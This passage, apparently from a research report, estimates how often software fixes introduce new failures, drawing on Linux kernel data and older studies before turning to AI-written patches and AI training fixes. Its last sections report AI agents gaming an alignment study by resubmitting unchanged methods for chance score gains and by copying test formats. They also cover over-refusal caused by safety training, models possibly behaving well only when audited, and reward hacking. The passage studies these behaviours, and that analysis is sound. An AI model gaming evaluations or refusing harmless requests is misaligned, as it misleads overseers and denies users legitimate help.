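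### Torvalds and Levin on late fixes

In September 2018, kernel developers argued about why some fixes cause more regressions than others, which even an accurate count of regressions doesn't explain. Each mainline release begins with a merge window, when Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, accepts new features. Release candidates follow, numbered rc1, rc2 and so on, and during this period he accepts mainly fixes.

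Levin (2018), in *Bug-introducing patches*, complained that almost all the patches in the last few release candidates were only two or three days old when they were merged. He argued that nobody could test them properly in that time and that many then caused regressions in the stable series. Earlier proposals included a final week or more of testing with no new patches, and a minimum time in linux-next, which combines the work waiting for the next release.

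Torvalds (2018), in *Bug-introducing patches*, objected that late fixes are a different kind of patch. Developers hold trivial repairs for the next merge window and send urgent ones immediately, so late fixes tend to deal with subtle problems in critical code, where mistakes are more likely and more noticeable. During the merge window, such fixes are hard to notice among thousands of ordinary changes. Torvalds argued that late fixes would therefore look less tested and more troublesome even if testing had no effect.

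Levin replied that all but one of the CoreOS regressions had entered mainline at rc5 or later. He also disputed Torvalds's description of late candidates, saying that many of their patches fix bugs from earlier releases rather than from the current one. A bug that has been in the kernel for years could wait a few more weeks while people test the fix.

Torvalds answered that the period from rc5 onwards makes up about a third of the cycle and that five cases are too few to matter. If fixes arrived evenly through the cycle, four or more out of five would fall in the last third about 5 percent of the time. Chance is therefore a possible explanation but not a very good one, and selection is better because it predicts this pattern. The patches Levin listed as responsible included fixes for an integer overflow and for a network driver that could fail if two operations happened in the wrong order,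 the kind of subtle problem Torvalds had in mind.

They also disagreed about what a delay would achieve. Torvalds said hardly anyone except automated test systems runs linux-next, so patches get most of their testing after he has merged them. He thought the stable maintainers should wait instead. Roeck agreed and said the rules for stable patches should be stricter. A longer wait would also leave the original bugs in place for longer.

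Both explanations could be true. Telling them apart would require comparing fixes of similar difficulty that waited for different lengths of time, ideally with the delay chosen at random. Torvalds's point means that an R estimated from routine fixes will be too low for urgent ones.

Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, suggested in 2020 that software might pick out risky patches for extra scrutiny. Qu has since built a classifier that flagged 92 percent of the bug-introducing changes in a test set from 2024 and 1.2 percent of the others. The reported precision of 98.7 percent implies that about half of the test changes introduced a bug. If only one change in twenty introduced a bug, about one flag in five would be a false alarm. The classifier learned only from bugs that someone had found, so it may do worse on the kinds that stay hidden.

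### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Recent records contain many more regressions but don't always include their causes. *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers* (Ruohonen and Alami, 2024) analysed 936 regressions that developers resolved between 2021 and 2024, using data from regzbot, the kernel's regression tracker. Developers took an average of 25 days to fix a regression after the first report, compared with about 109 days in an earlier study. About 55 percent of the regressions were in drivers. But regzbot does not search for the change that introduced a regression, so its data can't be used to separate fix-induced failures from those that came with new features.

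Linaro, an engineering company, runs automated tests on the kernel. Its *LKFT Test Stats* lists 83 regressions in 2025 and 212 releases in the long-term stable series, or 0.39 per release, up from 0.19 in 2021. If updates still contained about 91 patches each, the 2025 figure would be about 0.4 percent per patch. This rate includes only regressions that one set of tests can detect, and some of the increase since 2021 could come from larger updates or better tests.

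Hotfixes, updates released mainly to repair a previous one, give a rougher indication. In March 2026, the complaint *no codified stable release process?* (rolexhamster, 2026) drew replies from other readers of the Linux news site LWN, who pointed out that maintainers had recently published two updates to the 6.6 series solely to revert an earlier patch, and that the 6.12 series had received three hotfixes in two months. These comments show that regressions still reach users, but the ratio can't be calculated from them because they don't include the number of patches involved.

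Detection also appears to be changing quickly. *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) reports that the number of catalogued security vulnerabilities fixed per kernel version rose from an average of about 500 in the 6.x releases to 1,500 in version 7.2. So fast a rise is more likely to reflect better searching or reporting than much worse code. If people are now finding old bugs faster, the observed ratio for old fixes will rise even if R has not changed.

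### The range for R

The 4.4 series is the best basis for an estimate because it had been in use for four years when Corbet counted its regressions. The low estimate of R is about 0.06, which includes same-update repairs and does not correct for undiscovered failures.

For a high estimate, suppose untagged patches repaired regressions as often as tagged ones did, and people had found only half of the regressions that reached a release. The visible rate of 11.8 percent then doubles to 23.6 percent. Adding the 4.5 percent that developers repaired in the same update gives an R of about 0.28.

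Clearing 100 failures would take an average of 106 to 139 fixes. The upper part of the range overlaps with Brooks's estimate of 20 to 50 percent. R would reach one only if people had found fewer than one in eight of the released regressions. Nobody has measured detectability in the kernel, so the data can't rule this out, but it would mean that most fix-induced failures in some of the world's most widely used software had gone unnoticed for years.

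The range rests on the assumptions that each stable patch is a single fix that removes one failure and that errors in the tags roughly cancel out. Incomplete fixes would lower the threshold, but only to 0.9 even if one fix in ten failed. The measured fixes had usually spent some time in mainline before the stable maintainers copied them. A newly written fix may be riskier, although copying a fix into older code adds its own risk.

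The ratio of 0.28 is also an average over the whole kernel. In 83 percent of the chains that Xiao and colleagues found, all the bugs were in the same subsystem, so regressions mostly stay in the subsystem where they start. When failures rarely cross between subsystems, the spectral radius is close to the ratio of the riskiest subsystem. A subsystem whose fixes caused about four times as many regressions as the average could therefore be above the threshold while the kernel as a whole appeared safely below it.

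## Estimates from other software, from early systems to AI-written patches

Estimates of R from the Linux records range from about 0.06 to 0.28. Researchers have also published rates of bad fixes for telephone switches, operating systems, commercial software and, more recently, patches written by language models. Most of these rates also count incomplete fixes, so they are not yet estimates of R.

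### What an incorrect-fix rate measures

Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, distinguished two ways a fix can go wrong. It can have poor *coverage*, which is the extent to which it handles all the inputs that trigger the bug, or it can cause *disruption*, which is the damage it does on other inputs.

One of their examples comes from Rhino, which runs JavaScript code. Rhino did not support a method that JavaScript programs can define to handle calls to methods that don't exist. The first fix missed one type of call. The second handled every call but broke something else, so it failed the regression tests. The third worked. Two of the three fixes were bad, so the incorrect-fix rate was 67 percent. But if the second fix broke only one thing, the three fixes caused only one new failure.

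Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Linux security bugs in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* and called a fix incomplete whether it left some of the original defect or introduced a new one.

Even a mixed rate can show that fixing converges. Suppose a share x of fixes are bad, and each bad fix leaves its target in place and introduces one new failure. Each good fix removes one failure and each bad fix adds one, so the number of failures falls if x is below one half. If each bad fix introduces k failures, x has to be below 1/(1 + k).

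Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. They found that at least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. At 24.4 percent, the number of failures would grow only if each incorrect fix left its target in place and introduced more than about three new failures.

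The margin is smaller for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations. Yin and colleagues found that 39 percent of fixes for these bugs were incorrect. If each incorrect fix also left the original bug in place, an average of about 1.6 new failures per incorrect fix would be enough to reach the threshold.

They also found that 27 percent of incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files involved. That fits Brooks's explanation that the person making a repair often didn't write the code. But it would show that unfamiliarity leads to bad fixes only if these developers made a smaller share of the correct fixes.

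Gu and colleagues looked for bad fixes by searching bug trackers for reports that developers had closed and later reopened. They read the comments on some of these reports to see why. Across the Apache projects, they counted 1,977 bad fixes among 31,201 bugs, or 6.3 percent. Their headline figure of 9 percent also includes 830 duplicate reports, which don't count as separate failures here.

The rate per fix is probably higher than 6.3 percent, because some reported bugs never get a fix. Counting reopened reports also misses many regressions, because a user who runs into a side effect may not know which fix caused it and will probably file a new report.

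### Forty percent in a telephone switch

The highest rate for human-written fixes as a whole comes from 5ESS, a telephone switching system. In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, Purushothaman and Perry reported that nearly 40 percent of bug fixes in one subsystem introduced further bugs. The subsystem had almost 2 million lines of code, and the records covered about a decade. Their companion paper, *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes* (2005), examined the risk of small changes.

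Purushothaman and Perry looked for lines that one change had altered and a later change had altered again. If the later change was a bug fix, they assumed the earlier one had been wrong. But the later fix might have completed an incomplete repair, or removed an older bug from the same lines. They ruled out older bugs after checking a sample. Their method also misses any damage to other parts of the program, which they left for future work.

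The 40 percent also seems to apply only to fixes whose lines were later changed again. Purushothaman and Perry estimated from a count of files that about 60 percent of changed lines were changed again. If the same was true of fixes, about 24 percent of all fixes would appear, from later repairs, to have introduced faults.

Their other results also suggest that 40 percent is too high for fixes in general. Fewer than 4 percent of one-line changes led to an error. The rate rose with the size of the change, but it approached 50 percent only for changes of more than 500 lines, and 95 percent of changes affected fewer than 50 lines. If 40 percent of all fixes caused errors, an ordinary fix would be almost as risky as a change of more than 500 lines. Earlier work by Mockus and Weiss had instead found that fixes were less likely to cause errors than new development, because they were smaller.

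Purushothaman and Perry's data contradicted a claim they had heard from an industry expert that half of all one-line changes were wrong. But a small change can still do severe damage, and they cited a single-character change that caused an error costing a company $1.6 billion.

### Jones's private records and Adams's advice

Capers Jones, a consultant who collected software quality data for many years, published figures closer to R. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a post on a software blog, quotes his estimate that about 7 percent of repairs contain a new defect. In very complex and badly structured programs, the rate has exceeded 20 percent. The estimate of 7 percent leaves out incomplete fixes, so it corresponds to an R of 0.07 if each bad repair contains one new defect.

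A second set of figures gives nearly the same result. Jones's *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* reports an average of 5.00 defects per function point in American software around 2012. A function point is a unit of program size based on what the program does for its users. Bad fixes accounted for 0.40 of the 5.00 defects, or 8 percent. Once a team has fixed everything, the fix-induced share of failures equals R, so R is about 0.08.

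Both figures come from the same consultant, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Amit and Feitelson, in *Corrective Commit Probability*, describe his source as a database of many thousands of industry projects. Outsiders can't inspect those records to check how bad fixes were recognised or how long anyone waited for them to appear. Purushothaman and Perry also used a company's internal records, and one of the four operating systems that Yin and colleagues studied was commercial, but both groups published their studies. Gu and colleagues used public bug trackers, so anyone can repeat their count.

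In 1984 Adams, whose data on IBM products Wagner used, considered whether customers should install fixes for problems they had not yet run into. He concluded that most of the benefit came from removing a few defects that caused trouble often, which people usually found early. For most defects found later, he thought a typical customer would do better to install the fix only after running into the problem.

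Waiting can be better even when R is far below the threshold. Suppose a fix removes a defect that would affect a customer once in 1,000 years and, at Jones's rate, has a 7 percent chance of introducing one that would affect the same customer once in 10 years. On average, the fix prevents 0.001 problems a year and adds 0.007, so the customer is worse off.

A more direct way to estimate R is to record the cause of every regression. Mozilla's bug tracker has a "regressed by" field for this purpose. One could count the regressions caused by bug fixes and divide by the number of fixes. The result would exclude incomplete fixes but would also miss any regression whose cause nobody had traced.

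### Patches by language models

In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 security vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Each agent could read and edit the whole program and received an input that made it crash. Many earlier tests had accepted a patch if that one input no longer caused a crash. Shen and colleagues also tried related inputs that exploited the same vulnerability, compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version, and ran the project's own tests.

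The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2 percent of tasks but passed every check in only 59.2 percent. The published percentages imply the following breakdown.

| Result for Codex | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The original input still caused a crash | 6 |
| The original input no longer did, but related inputs did | 33 |
| None of these inputs caused a crash, but the program failed a behaviour check | 48 |
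| The patch passed every check | 126 |

Codex had not completely fixed the vulnerability in the 39 tasks where some input still caused a crash. The 48 tasks with wrong behaviour are harder to classify. Shen and colleagues compared each program with a correct version, so a mismatch could come from a mistake the patch introduced or an old one it left in place.

The compiler for mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, sometimes packaged a method's arguments wrongly, which later caused a crash. An AI agent's patch added a check at the point of the crash but did not correct the compiler, so the program could continue with the wrong arguments and return a wrong answer. The patch introduced no new defect, so it added nothing to R, but it made the original failure harder to detect. Gu and colleagues had warned that a bad fix can conceal a bug in this way.

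A patch by an agent called Buttercup caused a new failure in nDPI, which analyses network traffic. The patch prevented a memory error by deleting all the code that extracted information about encrypted connections, so nDPI lost that feature.

Two of the benchmark's averages give a rough range for R. In about 4.3 percent of cases, the patched program made a memory error on a harmless input that had caused none before. These failures are almost certainly new, but the figure leaves out patches that produce wrong answers without a memory error. At the high end, 36.6 percent of cases failed at least one behaviour check, but this figure includes old mistakes. If each patch that failed a check introduced one new failure, the observed ratio would be 0.37 on average, or 0.29 for Codex.

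Codex would probably reduce the number of failures even under pessimistic assumptions. Suppose that all 62 of its patches with wrong behaviour (the 48 above and 14 that also still crashed) left their targets in place and introduced one new failure each. Codex would then remove 126 of the 213 original failures and add 62, leaving 149. The same calculation for an older model, GPT-5, gives 215, a slight increase, but this is a worst case because it assumes that none of GPT-5's patches with wrong behaviour removed its target.

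The benchmark is harder than ordinary bug fixing in one respect, because Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose cause lay away from where the program crashed. They also altered the code so that agents could not simply reproduce fixes from their training data. In an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the original developers' fixes. Having memorised a safe fix for an old bug does not ensure that an agent will fix a new one safely.

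However, the checks missed some faults. Shen and colleagues found their test inputs with two automated searches of ten minutes each, much less testing than years of use. They reviewed the Codex patches that had passed and found that 7.1 percent left the cause partly unfixed. The range describes patches that no reviewer or maintainer had screened, while Yin and colleagues counted only mistakes that had already got past a pre-release filter.

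Estimating R from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming issues, also requires a separate count of new failures. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, found that three tools using Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 49 and 53 percent of the issues. A patch is accepted only if all the relevant tests pass. The unsolved share can't be read as an estimate of R, because a rejected patch may have missed its target or broken something else. A better measure would be the number of failures responsible for tests that passed before the patch and failed afterwards.

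### When a model revises the same code repeatedly

Liu, Liu and colleagues also examined 150 issues that at least one tool failed to solve. Agents often got stuck in repetitive loops because they kept to a mistaken plan. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results from earlier work, in which further conversation with a model produced variations on the same wrong repair.

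An agent stuck this way can have an R of zero and still never finish. Ding and colleagues also cite evidence that models introduce security weaknesses into new code about as often as inexperienced developers do. A model that did the same while repairing code could both fail to make progress and cause new failures.

As with the failure counts in reliability models, the number of vulnerabilities after each round would not show whether the AI model is introducing new vulnerabilities or failing to remove its targets. If a program goes from 10 vulnerabilities to 12 after five attempted fixes, R is 1.4 if the model removed five and introduced seven, but 0.4 if it removed none and introduced two. The model needs to introduce fewer vulnerabilities in the first case, but mainly needs to get better at removing its targets in the second.

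If someone asks a model to make a program faster or generally better, the revision is not a fix, so any vulnerabilities it introduces are fresh failures. To measure R, an experimenter would have to ask the model to remove a particular vulnerability in each round, check whether it was gone, and trace every new vulnerability to the revision that introduced it.

### The estimates on one scale

The last column of the table shows the number of new failures per fix if each bad fix introduced exactly one. "Up to" means the reported rate also includes incomplete fixes or older mistakes.

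| Source | Denominator | What counts as bad | Observation period | Reported rate | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purushothaman and Perry | Bug fixes in one 5ESS subsystem, probably only those whose lines changed again | A later bug fix changed the same lines | About ten years | 40% | Up to 0.40 |
| Yin and colleagues | Sampled fixes in four operating systems | The fix was incorrect and affected users | After release | 14.8–24.4% | Up to 0.15–0.24 |
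| Yin and colleagues, concurrency bugs | Fixes for concurrency bugs | The fix was incorrect | After release | 39% | Up to 0.39 |
| Gu and colleagues | All reported bugs in Apache projects | Developers reopened the bug because of a bad fix | Until July 2009 | 6.3% | Up to 0.06 |
| Jones | Repairs in private records | The repair contained a new defect | None given with the figure | 7%, or over 20% in the worst programs | 0.07, or over 0.20 |
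| Shen and colleagues, memory errors | 213 tasks for each of 11 AI agents | A harmless input caused a new memory error | 20 minutes of searching for inputs | 4.3% | 0.04 |
| Shen and colleagues, all behaviour checks | The same tasks | The program failed any behaviour check | The same search, plus project tests | 36.6% | Up to 0.37 |

None of these ratios reaches one, but they exclude undetected failures. If each incorrect fix in the 24.4 percent figure had introduced one known failure, R would exceed one only if people had found fewer than a quarter of the new failures.

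The similarity between the AI and human figures is weak evidence that AI agents fix software as safely as people do. The AI figures come from difficult security bugs and a short search, while the human figures come from many kinds of bugs and sometimes years of use. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same failures and check their patches the same way.

### Where the ratio could exceed one

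A module can be above the threshold even when the average is low, as in the earlier example with ten modules, but only if it receives a small enough share of the fixes. If each fix introduces A new failures on average, and a module receives a share s of all fixes, the ratio for fixes in that module can be at most A/s. With Jones's average of 0.07, a module that receives 5 percent of the fixes could have a ratio as high as 1.4 if all other fixes were harmless, while one that receives 20 percent could have a ratio no higher than 0.35.

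Failures often cluster in a few files. Walkinshaw and Minku, in *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?*, tested this popular rule on 100 systems, because previous studies had covered no more than three each. If a fifth of the files did receive 80 percent of the fixes, and the overall average were 0.07, the average for those files could be at most about 0.09. The overall average therefore mostly reflects the files that people fix most often, and a high ratio is more likely to go unnoticed in a small, rarely repaired module.

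If the new failures stay in that module and people keep finding and fixing them, its share of all fixes will grow. A module that has received 5 percent of the fixes each year for ten years is therefore unlikely to be far above the threshold, unless its new failures are hard to find or developers have become afraid to change it.

Data on whole projects support a similar argument. Amit and Feitelson studied 7,557 active projects on GitHub. They estimated that the lowest tenth spent less than 6 percent of their effort on fixing bugs and the highest tenth at least 39 percent. At those two limits, a project makes about 0.06 and 0.64 fixes for every change that is not a fix.

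This tenfold gap doesn't measure R, because harder tasks and more thorough bug-finding also increase the share of fixes, as Amit and Feitelson point out. If R alone explained the gap, and other changes introduced failures at the same rate everywhere, R would be 0.9 at the upper limit even if it were zero at the lower one. Amit and Feitelson also found that a project's share was stable from one year to the next. If R were well above one and developers kept finding the new failures, fixes would take up more and more of the work. However, a project that collapsed under its own fixes would no longer be active and so would not be in the sample.

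Very large changes have the highest ratio that the published rates support. In the 5ESS data, nearly half of changes to more than 500 lines introduced at least one error. If the number of errors per change follows a Poisson distribution, that means about 0.7 new failures per change. If errors cluster, so that a bad change contains more than two on average, the ratio exceeds one. Many of these changes added features rather than fixing failures, but rewriting a whole module to remove one bug is also a change of this size.

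## Estimating the ratio for AI training

In the 5ESS data, the largest changes caused errors most often. Training an AI model is an even larger change, because it can alter every weight at once. A programmer who rewrites one function leaves the code of the others unchanged, but a training run meant to remove one unwanted behavior can change the model's answer to any question.

### Why new failures are hard to count

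Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models. One was deception. A small model could correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but could give a different answer if the user offered a $200 tip for a pleasing one. The obvious fix is to train the model to ignore such additions to a question. One agent warned in its write-up that a model trained this way may learn to ignore all additions, including harmless requests for a particular format.

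How many failures such a fix would introduce is unclear, because nobody can point to individual defects in a model's weights and count them, as one can in ordinary software. Ignoring format requests could count as one failure, one per format, or one per prompt that contains such a request. The same fix could therefore have an R of one or of many thousands.

The count also depends on which behaviours the test covers. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests and answers all of 100 harmless ones, and a fix makes it refuse everything. The fix repairs 60 tasks and breaks 100. If the test had only 20 harmless requests, the fix would break 20, and with none it would appear to break nothing.

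The estimate also depends on how much worse a behaviour must get before it counts as a failure. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents submitted 340 retrained versions of a model with 32 billion weights, and an audit rated each version on ten kinds of misbehaviour. Only two versions got worse on any of the ten by more than sampling noise, but 224 failed to improve on at least one. The share of fixes with a side effect could therefore be under 1 percent or as high as 66 percent, depending on the cutoff.

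### The flip ratio

A workable substitute for R is the *flip ratio*, which compares the model's results on the same test before and after the fix. It is the number of tasks the model newly fails divided by the number it newly passes. If the ratio is below one, the model fails fewer tasks than before.

The flip ratio avoids the problem of units. If someone splits every task into ten near-copies, both counts rise tenfold and the ratio stays the same. It still depends on the choice of tasks and the pass mark.

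The name comes from work on image classifiers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) used the term *negative flip* for an image that an old model classified correctly and its replacement got wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Researchers usually report the share of negative flips and the accuracy of both models. These figures are enough to calculate the flip ratio, because the share of tasks newly passed equals the share newly failed plus the gain in accuracy. If a model newly fails 3 percent of tasks and its accuracy rises by 2 points, it newly passes 5 percent, so the flip ratio is 3/5, or 0.6.

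### Random variation pushes the ratio towards one

Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the images. If half of those differences were losses and half were gains, replacing one model with the other would give a flip ratio of one, even though no fix had been made.

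Language models add another source of variation because their output is usually partly random, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose a fix itself repairs 60 tasks and breaks 12, a flip ratio of 0.2. If chance also changes 50 other tasks from fail to pass and 50 from pass to fail, the model newly passes 110 tasks and newly fails 62, and the ratio appears to be 0.56. With the same random changes, a harmful fix that broke 60 tasks and repaired 12 would appear to have a ratio of about 1.8 instead of 5.

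Running the unchanged model twice shows how many flips to expect from chance. If e tasks flip each way on average, a corrected estimate is

(newly failed − e)/(newly passed − e).

The correction treats chance flips as separate from real ones. It is unreliable when a fix has few real effects, because its numerator and denominator are then both small differences between large numbers. Testing each version several times makes the correction more reliable.

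Some of the agents in Chen and colleagues' study tried to exploit this variation. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Training itself introduces random variation. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) measured this variation for BERT, an early language model. They trained BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, then replaced it with either a second copy trained from a different random seed or another model. The table gives their results as shares of a test with about 400 examples. The last column uses the flips between the two BERT copies as the baseline.

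| Replacement | Newly failed | Newly passed | Flip ratio | After subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with a different seed | 4.17% | 4.17% | 1.00 | – |
| A larger BERT | 5.88% | 7.60% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa | 4.66% | 7.85% | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| ALBERT | 6.86% | 7.10% | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The corrected figure for RoBERTa depends on a difference of about two examples, so it could easily be several times higher.

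The last column helps show whether a different model causes more losses than retraining alone, but it is the wrong correction for R when retraining is itself the fix. A failure caused by an unlucky seed would not exist without the retraining, and users encounter it on every run, so it counts toward R. The estimate should subtract only the flips that come and go between runs of the same trained model.

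A team can reduce these losses by training the new model to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. When Yan and colleagues did this with two image classifiers of the same design, the share of images that only the new model got wrong fell from 6.4 to 2.4 percent. The new model's accuracy barely changed, so the share that only it got right must have fallen by about as much, and the flip ratio stayed close to one.

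### Updates from one model version to the next

Later researchers counted negative flips in updates to larger language models. A version update adds abilities as well as correcting faults, so most of the failures it introduces count as fresh failures and can't be used to measure R. But these studies show how many cases a model can start getting wrong even as its average accuracy rises.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. In the worst cases, more than 60 percent of tasks flipped. Negative flips were especially common in summarisation, because a summary's score can fall slightly while the summary is still useful.

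Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five LLM updates that each raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. In one set of programming tasks, they analysed 43 to 125 tasks for each update that the old model had solved, and the new model failed 10 to 17 of them. In another test, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the new version named the howler monkey.

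On multiple-choice questions, the losses were largely questions on which the old model had been guessing, and low confidence in the old answer predicted a loss fairly well. On programming tasks, low confidence predicted losses not much better than chance.

Sheng and Lu had each model always choose the most probable next word. That makes the results repeatable, but a tiny change in the probabilities can still flip an answer. For this reason, Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) asked each version 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. A quarter of the questions marked as changed between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in a single run showed no reliable change over ten runs. The single run also missed 42 percent of the questions that did change reliably.

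Llama 3.1 got reliably worse on 10.3 percent of the questions and better on 11.0 percent, a flip ratio (worse to better) of 0.94, though other counts in the same paper imply 0.84. For the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the ratio was 0.83. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 and 2.8 points, respectively, because losses on some questions offset most of the gains on others.

The true ratios are probably lower, because Cacioli's threshold for a reliable change, a difference of two answers in ten, was too low. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least that much about half the time, even if nothing has changed. Still, most of the changes can't be noise. About 71 percent of the reliable changes for Llama were of four answers or more, which would happen by chance only about 12 percent of the time on a question like this.

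The overall ratio can also be below one even when the update did more harm than good in a particular subject. Cacioli's figures imply a flip ratio of about 1.5 for Llama in physics and 1.25 for Qwen in law.

### Editing an agent's instructions

In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the behaviour of AI agents without changing their weights. They edited a *skill*, a folder of written instructions that an agent uses during a task. The main tasks involved spreadsheets. AI analysts studied earlier attempts and proposed patches to the instructions, such as a rule to recalculate formulas after writing them.

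In one experiment, the researchers added one patch in each of ten rounds, choosing the one that did best on 32 validation tasks. In one round, the agent newly passed 57 tasks and newly failed 21, a flip ratio of 0.37. In another, it newly passed 26 and newly failed 46, a ratio of 1.77, even though that patch had also done best on the validation tasks.

Ni and colleagues inspected the flips and found that most of the repairs were related to the patch, while most of the losses were not. They attributed the losses to side effects, but tasks lost by chance would also be unrelated to the patch.

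Chance affects these results a great deal, because an attempt at a task often takes more than 30 steps. Across three random seeds with the same human-written instructions, the pass rate of the larger of the two agents had a standard deviation of about 8 points, or 16 tasks out of 200. The totals from two such runs would typically differ by about 23 tasks. If the patched agent varied as much, the second edit's net loss of 20 tasks could easily be chance, and the first edit's net gain of 36 would be only suggestive. If rerunning the unchanged instructions changed 15 tasks from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass, the corrected ratios would be 0.14 for the first edit and 2.8 for the second.

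Over all ten rounds, the pass rate in the best runs rose for a few rounds and then levelled off. When the pass rate is level, an agent loses about as many tasks as it gains, so the flip ratio must have risen to about one.

The same instructions can also help one model and harm another. A spreadsheet skill written by people at Anthropic raised the larger agent's pass rate from 28 to 48 percent and lowered the smaller one's from 19 to 10 percent. R therefore depends on the system as well as the fix, as it did with the kernel patch that was harmless in mainline.

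### Side effects of safety training

Chen and colleagues changed model weights. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score on several tests of the targeted misbehaviour. The researchers also tested each model's general knowledge, school mathematics and ability to follow instructions, and rejected any method that significantly lowered one of these.

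All ten reported methods lowered the score for following instructions. Five lowered it by 9.5 to 12 points, a net loss of 19 to 24 tasks on a test of 200. Every drop was within its margin of error, because the check could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

Together, however, the ten drops are hard to explain by chance. If the fixes had no effect on following instructions, ten independent scores would all drop only about once in a thousand times. These scores were not fully independent, because the ten fixes started from only five models. But even five drops out of five would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

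The clearest side effect was over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. A model can score well on a test of harmful requests just by refusing more often. In an experiment on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while methods that passed closed 29 percent. In the most extreme case, a model answered only 6 percent of harmless requests.

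Over-refusal also caused most of the rejections when the agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. In the run with 340 submissions, 73 failed a check, 69 of them for over-refusal. In a second run, on a model with 72 billion weights, 12 rejected submissions had better safety scores than the winner, and all 12 refused too much.

These rejections filter out faulty fixes before release, with less work than in software. When a reviewer finds a fault in a kernel patch, someone usually has to repair the patch. A team that can train another candidate in half an hour can discard the faulty one, so no one has to fix the failures it introduced. R can therefore be much lower for the fixes a team releases than for the fixes it tries.

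Another way to lower R is to restrict what a fix can change. The method in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a system to decline questions it can't answer but doesn't change the model that produces the answers, so the only new failure it can cause is a needless refusal. The developers set the threshold for refusing by measuring how many correct answers the system would lose.

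A fix may also reduce one kind of misbehaviour while strengthening another. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when a prompt changes in irrelevant ways. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied it to models deliberately trained to misbehave. It reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its success is measured. It also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. But it increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Africa and Mani suggested that the method reinforces whatever behaviour is already stable, and advised developers to deal with sycophancy first. They also cautioned that models trained to misbehave may be poor stand-ins for models that develop the same faults naturally.

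Side effects like these can form loops, as in the email filter that alternately blocked legitimate mail and let in spam. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones, and training it to be more helpful may then weaken its refusals. Researchers would need to measure both steps to know whether such a loop is above the threshold, but Chen and colleagues measured only the first.

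### Training that hides a failure

A model can also pass a test after training and still have the failure the test was meant to detect. Chen and colleagues showed this with prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. A team of agents worked on a single test and closed 71 percent of the gap to a perfect score. On two other tests of the same weakness, the new model closed the gap by 2 percent on one and widened it by 12 percent on the other. Someone who used only the first test would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

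Some agents tried to produce this result. Ten of the 39 methods flagged for cheating used training data that copied the format of a test, but none of the ten reached the top three in its run.

A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to recognise when someone is testing it and behaves well only then. To guard against this in the joint runs, Chen and colleagues had another AI model rate every conversation for signs that the audited model had recognised the audit, and rejected any submission whose rating rose. In the run with 340 submissions, 63 of the 73 rejections were for over-refusal alone, so at most ten submissions can have failed this check. But the rating relies on the model's output, so a model that recognised the audit without mentioning it would have passed.

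A model's score can even improve because the model has broken down. A model that produces only nonsense never gives harmful advice, so it would score as safe in an audit. Chen and colleagues added a separate check for this kind of breakdown.

All of these effects make the flip ratio too low, because a hidden failure counts as repaired. If a fix seems to repair 50 tasks and breaks 15, the ratio is 15/50 = 0.3. If it hid 20 of those failures instead of repairing them, the correct ratio is 15/30 = 0.5. If training also hid new failures from the test, the apparent ratio would be even lower.

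*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. The paper does not measure this risk. Chen and colleagues reduced it by working on failures that already have tests and by keeping one test for each failure hidden from the agents. They acknowledged that their methods might still harm abilities that nobody measured.

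### When one fix removes many failures

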